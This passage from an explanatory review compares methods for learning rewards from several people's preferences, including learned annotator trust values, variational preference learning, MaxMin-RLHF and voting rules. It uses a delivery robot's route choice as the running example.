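PrefMoE's router isn't told which person answered, so if Ana and Ben compare the same two routes, the model must give each route a single score for both of them, just like an ordinary reward model. It can usefully learn to apply different standards to different clips, but it can't represent two people who judge the same clip by different standards.

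The next table compares it with PrefMMT, the same system with one reward network. One hundred people answered all the comparisons for walking and mazes, and 10 answered all those for robot arms. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Tasks | One network | Four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (6 tasks) | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (2 tasks) | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arms (5 tasks) | 73.4 | 74.6 |

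PrefMoE's gain was small on the five robot-arm tasks, and it did worse on two of them. The researchers write that PrefMMT narrowly won in the medium-sized maze and explain why, but their table shows PrefMoE winning by 65.1 to 60.4.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to differences between annotators. Using the same number of comparisons, they found almost no gap between PrefMoE and PrefMMT when all the comparisons came from 10 annotators, and a large gap when they came from 100. Another of their experiments suggests that part of the benefit may come from averaging several networks. When they reversed a further 30% of answers at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and PrefMMT kept 74%, even though random reversals contain no groups to discover.

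Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the reward depend on the person. A network uses some of a user's comparisons to infer a probability distribution over a hidden description of that user. The reward model takes this description as an input, so it can score the same route differently for Ana and Ben. The data must show which comparisons came from the same user, and Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues point out in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) that such methods assume honest feedback. These methods suit a chatbot better than a delivery robot, which has to pick one route for everyone.

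### Learning whom to trust

Hosseini and colleagues take the opposite approach and assume that everyone should share one reward R. Their method gives each annotator k a trust value α_k:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(1) - R(2))\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate rationality coefficient, or trust value, for each annotator, except that the value can be negative. Suppose clip 1 is worth 2 points more than clip 2. An annotator with a trust value of 1 has an 88% chance of picking clip 1, one with a value of 0 picks at random, and one with a value of −1 has a 12% chance of picking clip 1. Training adjusts the reward and the trust values together. If an annotator is reliably wrong, the learner reverses that person's answers and uses them as evidence.

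In the main tests, three simulated annotators answered correctly and a fourth always gave the wrong answer. No two annotators judged the same pair of clips. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while PEBBLE, which treats all annotators as equally reliable, failed. The method also beat two others that filter or smooth suspicious answers.

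A further test used five annotators to teach a simulated robot to walk. These are some of the final scores:

| Annotators | 500 comparisons | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct | 891 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 correct, 1 reversed | 660 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 correct, 2 reversed | 65 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 correct, 2 random, 1 reversed | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 correct, 3 reversed | 36 | 17 | 14 |

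The method can recover from two hostile annotators out of five if it has enough data. Hosseini and colleagues write that it can recover when correct annotators outnumber reversed ones, but the fourth row shows that a correct majority isn't always enough. They suspect that early mistakes in the reward model led the robot to collect unhelpful behaviour.

The last row follows from a proof by Hosseini and colleagues that reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. The learner therefore can't determine from the comparisons whether two annotators are right and three are wrong, or the reverse. All the trust values start slightly positive, so the learner tends to adopt the majority's preferences.

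That is reasonable when there is a correct answer, but it can be harmful when people have different goals. Suppose the detour is closed, three annotators live on Ana's side of the fountain, and only Ben lives on the other. The three prefer the right-hand route, which passes under Ben's window. Ben honestly prefers the left, so he looks like a saboteur and the learner gives him a negative trust value. Each time he objects to the right-hand route, the learner counts his answer as another vote for it. An ordinary reward model would have counted his answers against that route.

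If Ben agreed with the others about the flower bed and disagreed only about the windows, his trust value might settle near zero, and the learner would ignore him on both. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one value per person is too simple when reliability varies by situation. They also say that honest differences in preference are typically not a concern in robotics because its objectives are more standardised, but this does not hold for the delivery robot.

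### Protecting the worst-off group

Once a learner has separate rewards, someone must choose a rule for combining them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, it finds the groups by expectation-maximisation on pairwise comparisons. It groups annotators rather than single answers, so the data must show which comparisons came from the same person.

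The rule gives a clear result when Ana lives alone on the left of the fountain and nine people live on the right.

| Route | Ana | Each of the nine others | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −4 | 0 | −0.4 | −4 |
| Detour | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | −4 | −3.6 | −4 |

A robot that maximises the average always goes under Ana's window, while one that follows the max-min rule takes the detour, where nobody loses more than a point.

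The main objection to rules that protect whoever is worst off, which Shirali and colleagues raised, is that the result depends on the arbitrary offset in each person's reward. Adding 10 points to Ana's rewards makes them 6, 9 and 10, so the nine others are always the worst off. The rule then picks the left-hand route, which is best for them, and no longer protects Ana. An engineer can fix the offsets by convention, for example by setting everyone's favourite option to zero as the table does, but this is a moral choice that the data can't justify.

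The rule can also increase the total loss. If the detour made everyone lose 1.9 points, it would still be the max-min choice, and the total loss would be 19 points instead of 4. How well the rule protects people depends on how accurately the learner groups them. If each person answers only a few comparisons, the learner may put people in the wrong groups, and a group that exists only in the model could determine the policy.

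### Which voting rule?

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, offers other rules. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a classic result, Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem, as support for maximising a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities. This gives an outcome that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off. However, all three routes in the table meet that standard, so the theorem doesn't help the robot choose between them. The choice depends on the weights, which someone has to set.

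*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats preference training as a tournament in which every comparison is a match, and proposes borrowing tournament rules. One such rule picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head to head, which is A in the earlier example with three answers. Asking about one pair more often doesn't change which answer wins that pair, so A wins however the engineer distributes the questions, which isn't true under the Borda ranking.

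A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. If three equal groups rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, each answer beats one rival and loses to the other by two to one. A maximal lottery, another rule in the survey, handles this by choosing at random, and in this case each answer has an equal chance.

Head-to-head rules also don't account for how much people care. Nine of the ten neighbours prefer the left-hand route to both alternatives, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the robot again always goes under Ana's window.

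All these rules assume that people answer honestly. Hosseini and colleagues cite an analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who found that even one annotator who answers strategically can cause arbitrarily large misalignment. Hosseini and colleagues also cite impossibility results that limit any defence.

### Where demonstrations fit in

The next table compares the methods, including the kind of data each one uses.

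| Method | Must the data show who gave it? | Output | Who sets the trade-off? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRD | Only which source produced each reward | A distribution over rewards | The engineer, or a person the agent asks later | Two finished rewards |
| Groups from rankings | No, but one person must give each whole ranking | One reward per group | Left open | Rankings |
| PrefMoE | No | One reward | Whoever answers most often | Comparisons |
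| Variational preference learning | Yes | One reward per user | Each user separately | Comparisons |
| Learned trust | Yes | One reward | Usually the majority | Comparisons |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Yes | One reward per group and a shared policy | The engineer who adopts the rule | Comparisons |

Only MIRD can readily use demonstrations as well as comparisons, because its two input rewards can be learned by any method. An engineer could infer one reward from the experts' demonstrations and another from the annotators' comparisons, then use MIRD to keep both under consideration. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't try this. They wrote most of their input rewards by hand and inferred one from the state of the kitchen, where a cake on the counter suggested that somebody likes cake. They note that MIRD could also use an imitation policy in place of one of the rewards.

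Myers and colleagues propose using demonstrations to pretrain their group rewards, so that people can rank fewer trajectories. The learner would then have to sort the demonstrations into the same groups as the rankings. That should be easier if the data records which demonstrations and rankings came from the same person, but then the method would no longer work on anonymous data.
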